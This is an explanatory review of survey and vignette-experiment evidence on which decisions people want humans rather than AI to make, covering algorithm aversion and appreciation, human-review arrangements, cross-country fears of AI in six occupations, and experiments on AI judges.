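# Which decisions people want kept for humans: the survey and experimental evidence

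## How do surveys measure which decisions people want kept human?

Pollsters, psychologists, legal scholars and computer scientists study which decisions people will leave to a computer and which they want a person to make, including decisions by judges, doctors, hiring managers, soldiers and legislators. Some put direct questions to a national sample, while others show volunteers a short story and vary who makes the decision in it. The field is young. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 studies from 2011 onward, and more than half of them date from 2023 or 2024. According to the review, people tend to support AI that adds to human ability, as in medical diagnosis, but become skeptical when it seems to replace human judgment or threaten rights. How strong that pattern appears depends a good deal on how researchers measure it.

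### The ladder of control

A survey question about whether AI should "be involved" in deciding if a prisoner is released early omits the most important detail, which is what the AI would do. *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (Baumann, Urman and colleagues, 2025), a two-wave survey in Switzerland, offered respondents four arrangements and included prisoner release among its cases.

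| Arrangement | What happens in a parole case |
|---|---|
| AI-only decision | The system reads the prisoner's file and grants or refuses release. No person reviews the result. |
| AI decides, a human checks | The system grants or refuses release. An official looks at every case and can overturn the outcome. |
| Human final decision, with AI advice | The system recommends an outcome. The board weighs the recommendation and decides. |
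| Human-only decision | The board decides, and AI plays no part, even as an adviser. |

The two middle options, a human deciding with AI advice and an AI deciding under human supervision, are easy to confuse, though they differ in who holds the power. An official who checks every case formally has the last word, but one with two hundred files to check may approve whatever the system proposes, and the arrangement then works much like an AI-only decision. Baumann and colleagues group both options under "human-AI collaboration". In mid-2023, about two thirds of answers, averaged over seven kinds of decision, fell into that group, with 41 percent wanting a human to decide with advice and 26 percent content for the AI to decide under supervision.

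Many polls offer only a yes or a no, with no scale for how much AI involvement people would accept. A "no" may then come from someone who wants AI excluded entirely or from someone who would welcome its advice.

### Trust, comfort, fear, acceptability, law

The verb in the question matters as much as the rung. In the parole board example, an imaginary respondent may trust a program to estimate the risk of a new crime better than a tired official does, but still be uncomfortable with a program making the decision. She may also fear AI in general, for reasons related to her own job rather than to prisons. She would call an AI decision on parole acceptable because she assumes that somebody will check it, and she would oppose a law banning AI from parole hearings because it would take away the advice too. These answers are consistent, but five polls that each asked only one of these questions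 would give five different accounts of her views.

Baumann and colleagues asked the same people how acceptable it would be for an AI system to make a decision and which rung of the ladder would be the best way to make it. In 2023, again averaged over the seven decisions, about 32 percent of answers to the first question were "rather" or "definitely" acceptable, while under 7 percent of answers to the second were for the AI-only decision. The second question spells out the human review that the first leaves open, and it asks what people would prefer rather than what they would tolerate.

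"Trust" is the most problematic of these words. Biały and colleagues found the word more than 100 times per paper on average, although only about a tenth of the papers focus on trust. It can mean trust in the software's reliability or in the hospital, court or company that runs it, so a respondent who does not trust AI in the courts may distrust the courts rather than the AI.

### Who answers, and what a sample can show

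For a probability sample, researchers draw people at random from a list that covers nearly the whole population, such as a register of addresses. An opt-in sample consists of volunteers, usually members of online panels who fill in questionnaires for small payments.

When respondents are drawn at random, statisticians can calculate how far chance alone may have shifted a result. If a share *p* of *n* randomly drawn people give an answer, the margin of error at the usual 95 percent level is 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). With 1,000 respondents who split evenly, the margin is about 3 percentage points either way. For a subgroup of 250 it is about 6 points, and for the difference between two such subgroups nearly 9, so a five-point gap between young and old in an ordinary poll may be due to chance. The margin covers only the error from random sampling, not errors that arise because people refused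 to take part or misread the question.

The margin-of-error formula isn't justified for samples of volunteers, though pollsters often report a margin anyway. They try to correct these samples with quotas and weights. The survey company behind the Swiss study, for instance, filled quotas for age, gender and language region, then weighted the answers by education and political orientation as well. These methods can adjust for the traits they include, but not for whatever led a person to join a panel. This is a particular concern on this subject because people who answer web questionnaires for money are probably more comfortable with computers than most people are.

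A vignette experiment tests whether changing one detail of a decision, such as who makes it, changes how people judge it. Researchers write versions of a short story that differ only in that detail and randomly assign each participant to read one. For example, one group reads that a parole board refused release, another reads that an AI system did, and both rate how fair the refusal was. Because the groups were formed at random, a clear difference in their ratings must come from the changed detail, even if the participants are volunteers. But the experiment can't show what share of a country would accept AI on parole boards, and the effect may be larger or smaller among people unlike the volunteers.

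Nearly 60 percent of the studies in the review by Biały and colleagues used surveys and 12 percent used survey experiments, so there is far more evidence on how people answer than on what influences their answers. The United States accounts for 28 percent of the papers.

### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

Two sets of experiments gave the field its best-known terms, and they seem at first to contradict each other.

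*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five studies with about 2,400 people. In three, participants played a business school's admissions officer and predicted how well real past applicants had done in their class. In the other two, they guessed how American states ranked by number of airline passengers. The researchers also built a statistical model to make these predictions from the same kinds of information. In four of the studies, they randomly assigned participants to first see the model's forecasts, a human's forecasts, both, or neither next to the true outcomes. Participants then chose whether their bonus pay would depend on the model's forecasts or the human's.

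Human forecasts had 15 to 29 percent more error than the model's for the students and 90 to 97 percent more for the airline passengers. Yet people who had seen the model forecast chose it less often than people who had not. Of those who saw both forecasters, 83 percent had seen the model outperform the human, and in three of the four comparisons even this group was clearly less likely to bet on the model than people who had not seen it forecast. This may be because seeing the model's errors lowered their confidence in it. In the first study, people who had seen neither forecaster rated their confidence in the model at 3.0 on a five-point scale, while those who had seen the model's errors rated it at 2.5. People who saw their own, larger errors did not reliably lose confidence in themselves.

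"Algorithm aversion" now means preferring a human's judgment to an algorithm's even when the algorithm is at least as accurate. The original finding was narrower, covering only how people respond after they see an algorithm make mistakes.

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, measured something else: how far people move toward advice. In their first experiment 202 participants guessed a man's weight from a photograph, received the advice "163 pounds" and guessed again. (He weighed 164.) Some read that the figure came from other people, some that it came from an algorithm. The measure, weight on advice, is

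(final guess − first guess) ÷ (advice − first guess).

Someone who first guesses 143 pounds, sees advice of 163 and revises to 152 has moved 9 of the 20 pounds toward the advice, a weight on advice of 0.45. That was the average when the advice was labeled as coming from an algorithm, compared with 0.30 when it was labeled as coming from people. The gap reappeared when people predicted the chart position of pop songs (0.37 against 0.21) and whether one stranger would find another attractive (0.38 against 0.26). Algorithm appreciation is the term for giving more weight to advice because it supposedly comes from an algorithm. Logg and colleagues asked 119 academic researchers to predict the attraction result, and on average the researchers wrongly predicted that people would give more weight to the human advice.

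Algorithm appreciation and algorithm aversion are more compatible than their names suggest. As Logg and colleagues point out, participants in the 2015 studies who had seen no track record also favored the model or were indifferent. Appreciation describes people's attitude before they have seen an algorithm fail, and aversion describes it afterward. Preferences also depend on whose estimate the algorithm's is compared with. With a bonus at stake, 88 percent of participants chose the algorithm's estimate over another participant's, but only 66 percent chose it over their own. Seventy national security professionals, who forecast more often in their work than the lay participants did, largely ignored advice whether it came from an algorithm or a person, and were less accurate than laypeople who had an algorithm's advice.

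Both sets of experiments are now dated. They used simple statistical models and averages of other people's guesses, and each task had a right answer that affected only the person guessing. The experiments did not measure whether participants thought an algorithm should have authority over a prisoner.

Later meta-analyses average the results of many such experiments. *Not all AI is created equal* (Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela, 2025) combined 440 results from 76,142 participants in two decades of consumer research. On average, people responded slightly worse to AI than to humans, by 0.21 standard deviations. If one person rates the human and another rates the AI, a gap of that size means that the human gets the higher rating about 56 times in 100. Results varied so widely that a new study could plausibly find strong aversion or strong appreciation. The gap was 0.28 when the AI had extensive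 autonomy and 0.05, too small to distinguish from zero, when its autonomy was limited. This matches the pattern found with the ladder of control, although most of these experiments did not use one. People also rated AI lower than a human expert but not lower than an ordinary person, and the expert comparison is the relevant one for decisions made by judges and doctors.

*AI aversion or appreciation* (2025), another meta-analysis published in *Psychological Bulletin* the same year, covers more than 160 studies and over 80,000 people, according to MIT Sloan's *Why people favor AI in certain domains but not others*. Coders rated each task on whether AI seemed more capable than a human and whether the task called for individual attention. People favored AI only where it seemed more capable and the task didn't call for individual attention, as in forecasting a product's sales. They preferred a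 human for skin cancer diagnosis, even though AI does it at least as well. Because the ratings came from coders and not participants, they are better evidence of which tasks people are averse to giving AI than of what participants were thinking.

### The word for the machine

Researchers have called roughly the same thing an algorithm, a computer program, a robot and artificial intelligence. Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues (2022), in *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!*, tested whether the choice of term matters. They gave each of 397 volunteers, most of them British, one of ten terms. People thought "artificial intelligence" sounded more complex than "computer" and more humanlike than most of the alternatives. But the term did not change how well they thought the machine would do on thirteen tasks compared with a human. They rated its ability to predict whether offenders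 will commit new crimes at about 2.5, on a scale where 3 meant "as good as a human".

For their second experiment, Langer and colleagues borrowed two vignettes from an earlier study by Min Kyung Lee. A worker named Chris is assigned a maintenance task in a factory in one, and receives a performance rating in a call center in the other. The 622 participants read either that a manager had made the decision or that a system, described by one of six terms, had made it without human intervention. Overall, they thought the decision fairer when it came from an "algorithm" or a "sophisticated statistical model" than from "artificial intelligence", and they trusted those two and the "robot" more. Ratings of procedural justice, meaning the fairness of how a decision is made rather than of its result, did not vary with the term. No term was rated best for both tasks. "Sophisticated statistical model"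 had the best ratings of the six for judging Chris's performance and the worst for assigning his maintenance work.

Lee had found no significant difference in trust between a manager and an algorithm that assigned work. Langer and colleagues reproduced that result with the terms "computer program" and "robot" but not with the other four they tested, and they conclude that a researcher's choice of words can determine whether a finding replicates. Their evidence is weaker than it sounds, because one of those four terms was "algorithm", the word Lee had used, so something besides vocabulary must have differed. Each version of the story also had only about 45 readers, so chance could have made the difference in trust significant for one term and not for another.

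The meta-analysis by Zehnle and colleagues also finds that responses vary with the label, and that robots get the least favorable ones. This fits poorly with Langer's experiment, in which participants trusted the robot, but only 13 of the 440 pooled results concerned robots, and studies of robots differ from studies of algorithms in much more than the label. Wording can shift ratings of trust and fairness, but there is no rule yet for which words raise or lower them, so small differences between polls that use different terms deserve little weight.

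### Answers about imagined systems

Most respondents have never dealt with an AI that decides on parole, so they have to imagine one. Baumann and colleagues tried to guide what people imagined by telling them in the introduction to think of voice assistants, shopping recommendations and self-driving cars, and to put aside the murderous film computers Skynet and HAL 9000. Many experimenters provide much less information, and participants often learn little about the system beyond its label.

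Only about 1 percent of the Swiss answers on the ladder in 2023 were "I don't know", although the questions covered matters as grave as ending a patient's therapy. But people can answer sincerely and still change their minds when they learn the facts. In the larger airline study by Dietvorst and colleagues, the model ranked 6 of the 50 states exactly right. Participants with no experience of the model expected about 30, and those who had watched it make ten forecasts expected about 15.

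Economists distinguish stated preference, what people say they would choose, from revealed preference, what they choose when the choice is real. The founding experiments tied small amounts of real money to the outcome, but most later ones did not. Zehnle and colleagues pooled results from many studies, and 88 percent of those results came from studies without such stakes, while 95 percent came from studies conducted outside the field.

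Some people who know little about a technology still give firm answers about its use. Someone who believes that only a person may decide about another person's liberty has a principle-based objection, which remains however well AI does the job. Someone who objects because she has read that the software used for these decisions makes bad predictions has a performance-based objection, which would fall away if AI did the job well enough. A question about acceptability does not distinguish the two objections, because both people would answer "not acceptable at all".

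## Which decisions and jobs do people most want kept human?

When surveys ask the same people the same question about several roles, people most want to keep courts, parole and emotional support human, and are least concerned to do so for journalism, travel and everyday communication. Separate polls about AI judges and AI doctors can't show which people resist more, because differences in wording or sample may explain the results. Very few people want AI alone to decide any serious matter, but how much help they would accept from it varies more from role to role.

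### Decisions that institutions make about people

In July 2026, the National AI Opinion Monitor, a project led by Rutgers University researchers, asked 5,154 American adults about five decisions: hiring, loans, college admission, parole, and priority for a medical procedure. Fewer than one in ten would let AI make the final decision in these cases without human supervision, according to Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*. Between 45 and 54 percent, depending on the decision, wanted no AI involved.

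Support varies more between decisions for the middle option, in which AI assists but doesn't make the final decision. For hiring, 34 percent would allow it, compared with 26 percent for parole. The sample is opt-in, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but there is no obvious reason for volunteers to rank hiring and parole differently from other people.

The shares of people who accept AI-only decisions are too low to rank the five matters. When the same project surveyed 1,728 New Jersey residents in the summer of 2025, between 7 and 9 percent accepted AI final decisions on each matter, according to Rutgers' *Report Finds Broad Adoption of AI in New Jersey*. Support can't fall much lower, and some of it may come from respondents who didn't read the questions.

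The Swiss survey by Baumann and colleagues found about as little support for AI-only decisions in 2023 as the American survey did, but only about a quarter of its answers favored a human-only decision, roughly half the American figure. The Swiss list mixed grave matters, such as ending a therapy or releasing a prisoner, with detecting fake news and pricing insurance. This mix probably lowered the average support for human-only decisions. The surveys were also conducted three years apart in different countries.

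More people want access to a human than want AI excluded. Johns Hopkins University researchers polled 2,122 US adults, and more than 73 percent wanted a legal right to deal with a person in medicine, court, schools and benefits offices, according to The Independent's *Hate talking to AI customer support?* (2026). Support crossed party lines and extended to the people who view AI most positively. Such a right would not require humans to make every decision. A benefits office could let AI decide claims by default, as long as an official took over whenever a claimant asked.

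Support for disclosure is about as high as support for a right to a person, and it barely varies by setting. In the 2026 survey by Rutgers, 76 percent wanted employers to disclose when AI evaluates workers or applicants, 76 percent wanted companies to disclose when AI makes decisions about customers, and 77 percent wanted schools to disclose when AI evaluates students. Fewer than 6 percent disagreed with any of these requirements. Ranking the roles people want protected by their answers to questions about safeguards would therefore show little difference between them.

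### What people trust AI to do

Some of the difference between hiring and parole may come from what people think AI is good at. The polling company YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 US adult citizens between March 31 and April 2 how much they trusted AI with four kinds of task.

| Task | A great deal or a fair amount | Not much or not at all |
|---|---|---|
| Provide accurate information | 47% | 45% |
| Create original ideas | 38% | 52% |
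| Make unbiased decisions | 32% | 56% |
| Make ethical decisions | 23% | 64% |

Trust in machines is half as high for ethical decisions as for information. Parole boards and courts have to make decisions that are both unbiased and ethical, and these two tasks rank lowest in the table. The low figure for unbiased decisions is more surprising, because a common argument for handing decisions to machines is that they are not prejudiced.

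People are also reluctant to let AI make small decisions. The consultancy EY (2026) surveyed more than 18,000 people in several countries. Only 36 percent would trust AI to apply discounts automatically, and 34 percent would rely on it to handle customer service. If a poll finds that people don't want AI to decide parole, this may partly reflect a general reluctance to use AI, rather than just the seriousness of parole.

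People also don't accept or reject AI by field. In an April 2025 poll (Quinnipiac University, 2025), 59 percent of Americans thought AI would do more good than harm in medical advances, and 24 percent expected more harm. But only 23 percent were comfortable with an AI tool that screens health insurance claims, and 71 percent were not. For bank loan applications, the figures were 27 and 67 percent. The word "screens" doesn't specify whether a person looks at the claim afterward, so some of the 71 percent may have pictured AI deciding alone and others AI only sorting the paperwork first. In either case, a claims tool can leave a particular patient without treatment, whereas a medical discovery may help anybody.

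The Pew Research Center found a similar split when it asked 5,410 US adults in August 2024 whether AI would have a positive effect on various parts of life over the next 20 years (results in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*). Forty-four percent expected a positive effect on medical care, compared with 24 percent for school education, 19 percent for criminal justice, 9 percent for elections and 7 percent for personal relationships. But medicine does not have this lead when people are asked who should decide. At least 45 percent of the Rutgers respondents wanted no AI involved in deciding which patients get priority for a procedure.

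AI experts are more optimistic about AI than the public, except on elections. Pew also surveyed 1,013 people who had written for or presented at AI conferences. Of these, 84 percent expected AI to have a positive effect on medical care, 32 percent on criminal justice and 11 percent on elections. The share for elections was about the same as among the public.

### Tasks in private life

In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) asked about tasks that people could hand over to AI themselves, whereas most of the questions so far were about an employer, a bank or a court using AI on the respondent. Between April and July 2026 they recruited 289 American adults who had used AI, first through their own contacts and then through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. They wrote 45 short scenarios, five for each of nine areas of life, and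 each participant judged one randomly chosen scenario from each area. The main question was how much of the task participants would want an AI system to do if it could do all of it. Answers were scored on a scale from "none" (0) to "the entire amount" (4).

| Area of life | Average preference (0–4) |
|---|---|
| Travel | 2.40 |
| Communication | 2.37 |
| Learning | 2.26 |
| Household | 2.09 |
| Personal finance | 2.07 |
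| Work | 1.96 |
| Physical health | 1.95 |
| Creative work | 1.93 |
| Mental health and emotional support | 1.51 |

Participants were unusually reluctant to have AI handle mental health. In 32 percent of the answers about it, they wanted AI to do none of the task, compared with 10 percent for travel. Most of the other areas had similar averages, but an average can hide disagreement. Personal finance was in the middle on average, yet 19 percent of the answers about it were "none" and 17 percent were "the entire amount".

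These participants liked AI far more than the public does. About 62 percent had a positive attitude to it, and more than half used a chatbot or similar tool at least daily. Even so, they wanted AI to do the whole task in only 10 percent of answers about physical health and 10 percent of those about mental health. Across all nine areas, they rejected AI completely in only 16 percent of answers, against 45 to 54 percent in the Rutgers survey. Their more positive attitude to AI must explain part of that difference. Control over the outcome probably explains some of it too, since a traveler who dislikes an AI's itinerary can book another, while an applicant turned down by a bank's AI has no such option.

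The order of the areas also depends on the five tasks used to represent each one. The physical health tasks included suggesting what a set of symptoms might mean, and the area would presumably have scored higher if more of its tasks had involved booking appointments. Tasks received fewer than 60 answers each on average, too few for Wheeler and colleagues to compare them reliably.

Participants also rated, from 1 to 5, how much they trusted an AI agent, a human worker, and a human working with AI to complete the task. The averages were 3.02 for the AI, 3.41 for the human and 3.43 for the two together. Participants trusted the team about 0.4 points more than the AI alone, but almost no more than the human alone. If people wanted AI mainly because they thought it improved a human's work, they should have trusted the team noticeably more than the human alone.

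Wheeler and colleagues tested which survey answers were associated with wanting more automation, holding the other answers constant. Trust in the AI agent had the strongest association, with about 0.47 more points of preferred automation for each extra point of trust. But the two measures are close to the same thing, since someone who trusts an agent to book a flight will tend to want it to book the flight. People who worried more that life would become less fulfilling wanted slightly less automation. Privacy concern was highest for mental health and money, but it was not independently associated with how much automation people wanted.

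The researchers conclude that people want "bounded autonomy", in which AI does much of the work and a human keeps the authority to approve it. One participant wanted the AI to act "autonomously" but also wanted to "approve and review major changes". Their count of the written answers supports this conclusion less strongly than the phrase suggests. Two thirds of the answers asked for help or collaboration and nearly half asked the AI to carry out the task itself, but only 9 percent explicitly kept a right to review, approve or overrule. The question was how the AI should perform the task, so many people may have taken their own approval for granted. Participants who wanted no AI were not shown the question.

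Participants wanted different things from AI depending on the task. In 92 percent of the written answers about emotional distress, they described AI as a helper or companion in the work, while in 77 percent of the answers about scheduling appointments, they told the AI to do the job itself. They would pay nothing for a one-time AI service in 44 percent of the answers about mental health, compared with 29 percent across all areas.

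### Six occupations in 20 countries

The widest comparison outside the United States is Dong, Conway and colleagues' *Fears about Artificial Intelligence across 20 countries and six domains of application* (2026). They asked about doctors, judges, managers, care workers, religious workers and journalists. They used a commercial panel to survey 500 people in each country, matched to the population by age and gender. They don't report when they ran the survey, but their ethics approval number is from 2021 and the article first appeared online in 2024, so the answers are at least two years old and could be five. A one-minute video introduced AI through self-driving cars, the voice assistant Siri, and online advertisements and news feeds. Many participants were probably picturing systems much weaker than today's.

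People in all 20 countries feared AI judges the most or second most of the six jobs. In 17 of the countries, they feared AI journalists the least or second least. People were asked how afraid they were of AI in each job, with no mention of human review, so the question covers both an AI that replaces judges and one that drafts their rulings.

To explain the fears, Dong and colleagues propose that people compare what a job demands with what AI can be. They measured each part on a scale from 0 to 100:

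1. For each job, participants rated how warm, sincere, tolerant, fair, competent, determined, intelligent and imaginative a good holder of it should be.
2. They rated how far AI, at its full potential, could have each of the same eight traits.
3. They rated how afraid they were of AI in each job.

The researchers then counted, for every participant and job, the traits on which AI's rating was at least as high as the job's requirement. This match count runs from 0 to 8, and the prediction is that a higher count goes with less fear. An invented participant might give these ratings:

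| Trait | AI's potential | Needed by a judge | Needed by a journalist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm | 20 | 40 | 15 |
| Sincere | 35 | 85 | 70 |
| Tolerant | 50 | 70 | 45 |
| Fair | 60 | 100 | 75 |
| Competent | 85 | 95 | 80 |
| Determined | 70 | 70 | 90 |
| Intelligent | 95 | 90 | 80 |
| Imaginative | 40 | 30 | 35 |

She thinks AI can be as determined, intelligent and imaginative as a judge needs to be, so the match count for a judge is 3. For a journalist, she thinks AI falls short only on sincerity, fairness and determination, so the count is 5. The model predicts that she will fear an AI judge more than an AI journalist, but only by about 2 points out of 100, because each additional match in the data was associated with about 1 point less fear. The count is also crude, since a 40-point shortfall in a judge's fairness counts the same as a 10-point shortfall in competence.

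Among individuals, the match count accounts for only 0.4 percent of the variation in fear, so knowing how someone rates AI and judges barely helps predict how much they fear AI judges. When the researchers average the answers for each job in each country, reducing 10,000 people's answers to 120 averages, the match count accounts for 40 percent of the variation across those averages. Averaging over 500 people cancels most individual differences, including some people's habit of using only the top of every scale, which can make a faint tendency visible.

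The 40 percent reflects differences between jobs as well as between countries. Each country contributes six averages, one per job, and people nearly everywhere fear AI more in some jobs than in others. When Dong and colleagues let each job have its own baseline level of fear, the share fell to 15 percent.

People's requirements for a job on their own accounted for about 28 percent of the variation between these averages, while beliefs about AI's potential on their own accounted for almost none. People tend to fear AI in jobs where they expect a lot of whoever does the work, human or not. This makes it less likely that better opinions of AI in general would calm fears about particular jobs, though a single survey can't show whether they would.

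The model fails most clearly on judges, typically predicting much less fear of AI judges than people report. Dong and colleagues infer that factors outside the model largely drive this concern. The Max Planck Society's *How cultural factors shape perceptions of AI in the workplace* suggests that the difference is one of control, since readers decide what to do with an article but have little choice about a court's ruling. The survey did not measure control, so this is a conjecture. It would fit the American data on parole and an oddity in Pew's results, where only 10 percent of Americans expected AI to improve the news. People may think AI will make journalism worse without fearing it, because they can stop reading.

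Six jobs are too few for a general ranking, and Dong and colleagues chose ones that were likely to be controversial somewhere. *What Makes AI Applications Acceptable or Unacceptable?* (2025) has a much longer list, including asylum cases, small claims courts, election management, university admission and childbirth. But its items give AI different amounts of control. The item on criminal sentences specifies that no human reviews them, while the one on asylum cases mentions only relying on AI to decide. If people rate two such items differently, the reason may as easily be the lack of human review as the role.

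### Differences between countries

In the survey by Dong and colleagues, average fear was highest in India, Saudi Arabia and the United States, at above 64 out of 100, and lowest in Turkey, Japan and China, at below 53. Germany fell in between, according to the Max Planck Society.

Averages from samples of 500 would differ somewhat even if all countries were alike. To see by how much, the researchers built 20 artificial countries, each from 500 answers drawn at random from all participants. For a given job, the artificial countries' averages typically lay 1 or 2 points from their common mean, compared with about 4 to 6 points for the real countries. The national differences are therefore real but modest on a 100-point scale, and judges rank at or near the top in every country.

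Nobody has a good explanation yet for why these fears differ between countries. Dong and colleagues compared the fears with national income, religiosity, the rule of law, investment in AI and several measures of culture, and found no significant correlation for any of the six jobs. With only 20 countries, a correlation must reach about 0.44 to be significant, so the study could have missed moderate relationships. The trait model doesn't fully explain the differences either. In China, Japan and Turkey, the three least fearful countries, a better match between AI and a job was not associated with less fear. The researchers don't read much into this, because a few exceptions among 20 countries are expected by chance.

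Some of the difference between countries could also arise because people in some countries choose the ends of a scale more readily than people in others, and so report more fear without feeling more. Comparing how jobs rank within each country avoids this problem, which is one reason to give more weight to where judges rank than to the gap between India and Japan.

In each country, a majority of participants overestimated how afraid their compatriots were on average, because they started from their own fear and adjusted upward. The share of answers that were too high ranged from 51 percent in China to 64 percent in Nigeria. Offering some participants in Britain and South Korea a reward for accuracy made no significant difference. Politicians and managers who rely on their impression of public fear may also overestimate it.

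A country's general enthusiasm for AI does not reliably predict how much its people fear AI in particular jobs. Stanford HAI reports a 2025 survey of 48,340 people in 47 countries by the University of Melbourne and the consultancy KPMG. In India, Saudi Arabia and China, more than 80 percent of employees said they regularly used AI at work, and their trust in it was similarly high. In most North American and European countries, about half used it regularly and between 40 and 48 percent trusted it. Yet people in India and Saudi Arabia have some of the strongest fears of AI in the six occupations, while people in China have little fear of it there.

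Part of the mismatch may come from the samples. The Melbourne survey ran online and overrepresented young, urban and educated people in emerging economies, although its researchers say the differences between countries remain after they control for age and education. The two surveys are also some years apart, and opinion can change quickly. Ipsos, a polling company, found that concern about AI products in India rose by 14 percentage points between 2024 and 2025, while excitement rose by 2. The questions also differ. An office worker in Mumbai who uses AI to write reports is still in charge of them, and can trust it for that while dreading an AI judge.

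## Would people accept an AI judge?

Courts are among the places where people least want AI to make decisions, and vignette experiments can show how much of that reluctance is due to the judge being an AI. Americans in these experiments rate an AI judge as less fair than a human one, usually by a modest amount, but they are much more reluctant to take their own case to it.

### The same case before a human and an algorithm

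Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022), in *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, ran two vignette experiments about a 25-year-old named John. In September 2020, 1,710 Americans from an online panel, matched to the population by age, gender, race and politics, each read one of three stories. In the first, John wants a refund for a $2,500 camera that he says arrived with a smudge on the lens. In the second, he asks for bail after police find four pounds of marijuana in his car. In the third, he awaits sentencing for manslaughter because a bank teller died of a heart attack when he robbed her bank. John loses in every story, and his sentence for manslaughter is the maximum of fifteen years.

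Some participants read that a human had made the decision, and others that an algorithm had made it alone. The stories described both as highly competent. In the bail story, for example, both could predict "to a very high degree of accuracy" whether a defendant would flee or commit another crime. Participants rated how strongly they agreed that the procedure was fair, from 1 to 7. The algorithm's average rating was 0.47 points lower than the human's. The averages for each case come from the researchers' regression results.

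| Case | Human decides | Algorithm decides | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund | 3.59 | 3.24 | 0.35 |
| Bail | 4.63 | 4.22 | 0.41 |
| Sentencing | 4.97 | 4.42 | 0.56 |

The gap looks largest for sentencing, which calls for moral judgment and puts ten years of John's life at stake, but it exceeds the refund gap by only 0.20, with a margin of error of about 0.45. Chen and colleagues found no evidence that people object more to an algorithm when the stakes are higher, though with this sample they could easily have missed a real difference.

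Perceived fairness depended more on the kind of case than on whether the judge was a human or an algorithm. Participants thought an algorithm that gave John the maximum sentence was fairer than a human who refused him a refund. Chen and colleagues suggest that people may distrust private arbitration, which settled the refund dispute, whereas a public court handled the other two cases. Participants may also have believed John about the smudge.

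The second experiment, in March 2021, used only the bail story and 5,086 new participants. Participants rated the human judge 0.58 points higher on average, about a third of a standard deviation. At that difference, a randomly chosen rating of the human judge would be higher than a randomly chosen rating of the AI judge about 59 times in 100.

### Being heard by a machine

Psychologists who study procedural justice have found that people obey the law partly because they think its procedures are fair, and that they care about having a say even when they lose. A hearing is useful because a defendant can correct a mistake in his file or explain that his family depends on his wages. It may also matter for its own sake. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron argues that legal procedures treat people "with respect", as having their own view of how the law applies to them. If this respect is the main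 value of a hearing, a machine that only processes a defendant's words might not provide it.

Chen and colleagues tested this by giving John a hearing in only some versions of the story. When the hearing was before an algorithm, he spoke to a computer that transcribed his words, and the algorithm used the hearing to assess his credibility and emotions. They also varied whether anyone could understand the decision. In the understandable version, the judge or algorithm followed a flowchart, so John could work out how much each factor had counted. In the other version, the reasoning was too complex to describe in simple terms.

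In the bail experiment, a hearing raised fairness ratings by 0.29 points and an understandable decision raised them by 0.30. Both raised ratings for the algorithm as well as the human judge, so participants saw some value in a hearing before a machine. But they may have valued it less than a hearing before a human. A hearing added 0.36 points for the human and 0.23 for the algorithm, and in the first experiment the figures were 0.47 and 0.13. Neither difference is statistically significant by itself, but together they come very close to significance.

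The two improvements together add about 0.58 points, the same as the gap between the human and the algorithm. Participants therefore rated an algorithm that held a hearing and gave an understandable decision about as fair as a human judge who did neither. Chen and colleagues call this "algorithmic offsetting" and conclude that human judges' advantage in perceived fairness can be eliminated.

That conclusion depends on an unequal comparison, because a human judge can hold hearings and explain decisions too. When neither gave John a hearing, the human led by 0.52 points, and when both did, by 0.65. Hearings make an AI court seem fairer, but they don't bring it closer to a human court that also offers them. Using hearings to offset the human advantage is more relevant where the alternative is a human who decides from the file alone, as an overloaded court might. An AI system could probably hear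 every defendant at little cost. But Chen and colleagues warn that a court could hold long hearings that never change the outcome, only to make its procedure look fair.

The experiments may understate how much hearings matter. Around a fifth of participants misremembered whether John had had a hearing, which would tend to reduce the difference in ratings between the versions with and without one.

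### Do people expect an AI judge to make more mistakes?

After rating fairness, participants answered four more questions about the judge or algorithm: whether it had considered all the relevant facts, whether it had understood John's perspective, how often its decisions were correct, and whether John would have felt able to voice his arguments. Chen and colleagues applied mediation analysis to the answers from the bail experiment. For each belief, they estimated how much smaller the fairness gap would be if people held that belief equally about the human and the algorithm.

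| Belief about the judge or algorithm | Share of the fairness gap |
|---|---|
| How often its decisions are correct | 29% |
| Whether it considered all the relevant facts | 27% |
| Whether it understood John's perspective | 12% |
| Whether John felt able to voice his arguments | 2% |

On these figures, people rate the algorithm lower mainly because they expect it to decide badly, even though the story had told them it was very accurate. If so, proof that AI judges made fewer errors might reduce their resistance.

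Despite the 2 percent for voice, the hearing results show that being heard affects perceived fairness. In this experiment, the researchers gave John a hearing equally often before the human and the algorithm, so his opportunity to speak could hardly explain why people preferred the human.

The figures for accuracy and thoroughness are also uncertain. Chen and colleagues randomly assigned who decided the case, but not what participants believed about it. Participants rated fairness first, so someone who disliked the idea of an AI judge may have rated it lower on every later question, including accuracy. Thoroughness is also hard to classify. The researchers treat it as a "hard" factor like accuracy rather than a "soft" one like understanding, but a defendant who wants to be heard presumably wants the judge to take account of what he said. The four beliefs together leave roughly 30 percent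 of the gap unexplained, and objections on principle may account for some of the rest.

### Taking one's own case to an AI judge

Unlike John's readers, who judged somebody else's misfortune, participants in *Perceptions of Justice By Algorithms* (Yalcin, Themeli and colleagues, 2022) imagined that they themselves were divorcing by mutual agreement. The two experiments recruited 608 and 1,214 Americans from Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Participants read either that an experienced local judge would handle the case or that a fully automated AI system would resolve it using legislation and case law.

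In the larger experiment, participants rated how fair, unbiased, trustworthy and predictable the judge was, and the average of the four ratings measured trust. The human scored 6.6 out of 9 and the AI 5.7, which is still above the midpoint of the scale. The gap was much wider when participants rated how likely they were to submit the case to the court. On a scale from 1 to 11, the average was 8.3 with a human judge and 5.4 with an AI. In the same terms as before, the human would get the higher rating about 65 times in 100 for trust and about 77 times in 100 for willingness to go to court. The smaller experiment gave almost the same results.

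Participants were reluctant even though they expected the AI to be faster and cheaper. This is a problem for court administrators who hope AI will clear their backlogs, because they would most plausibly start by automating uncontested cases like this divorce. If people stay away from an AI court, cheaper procedures won't give them better access to justice.

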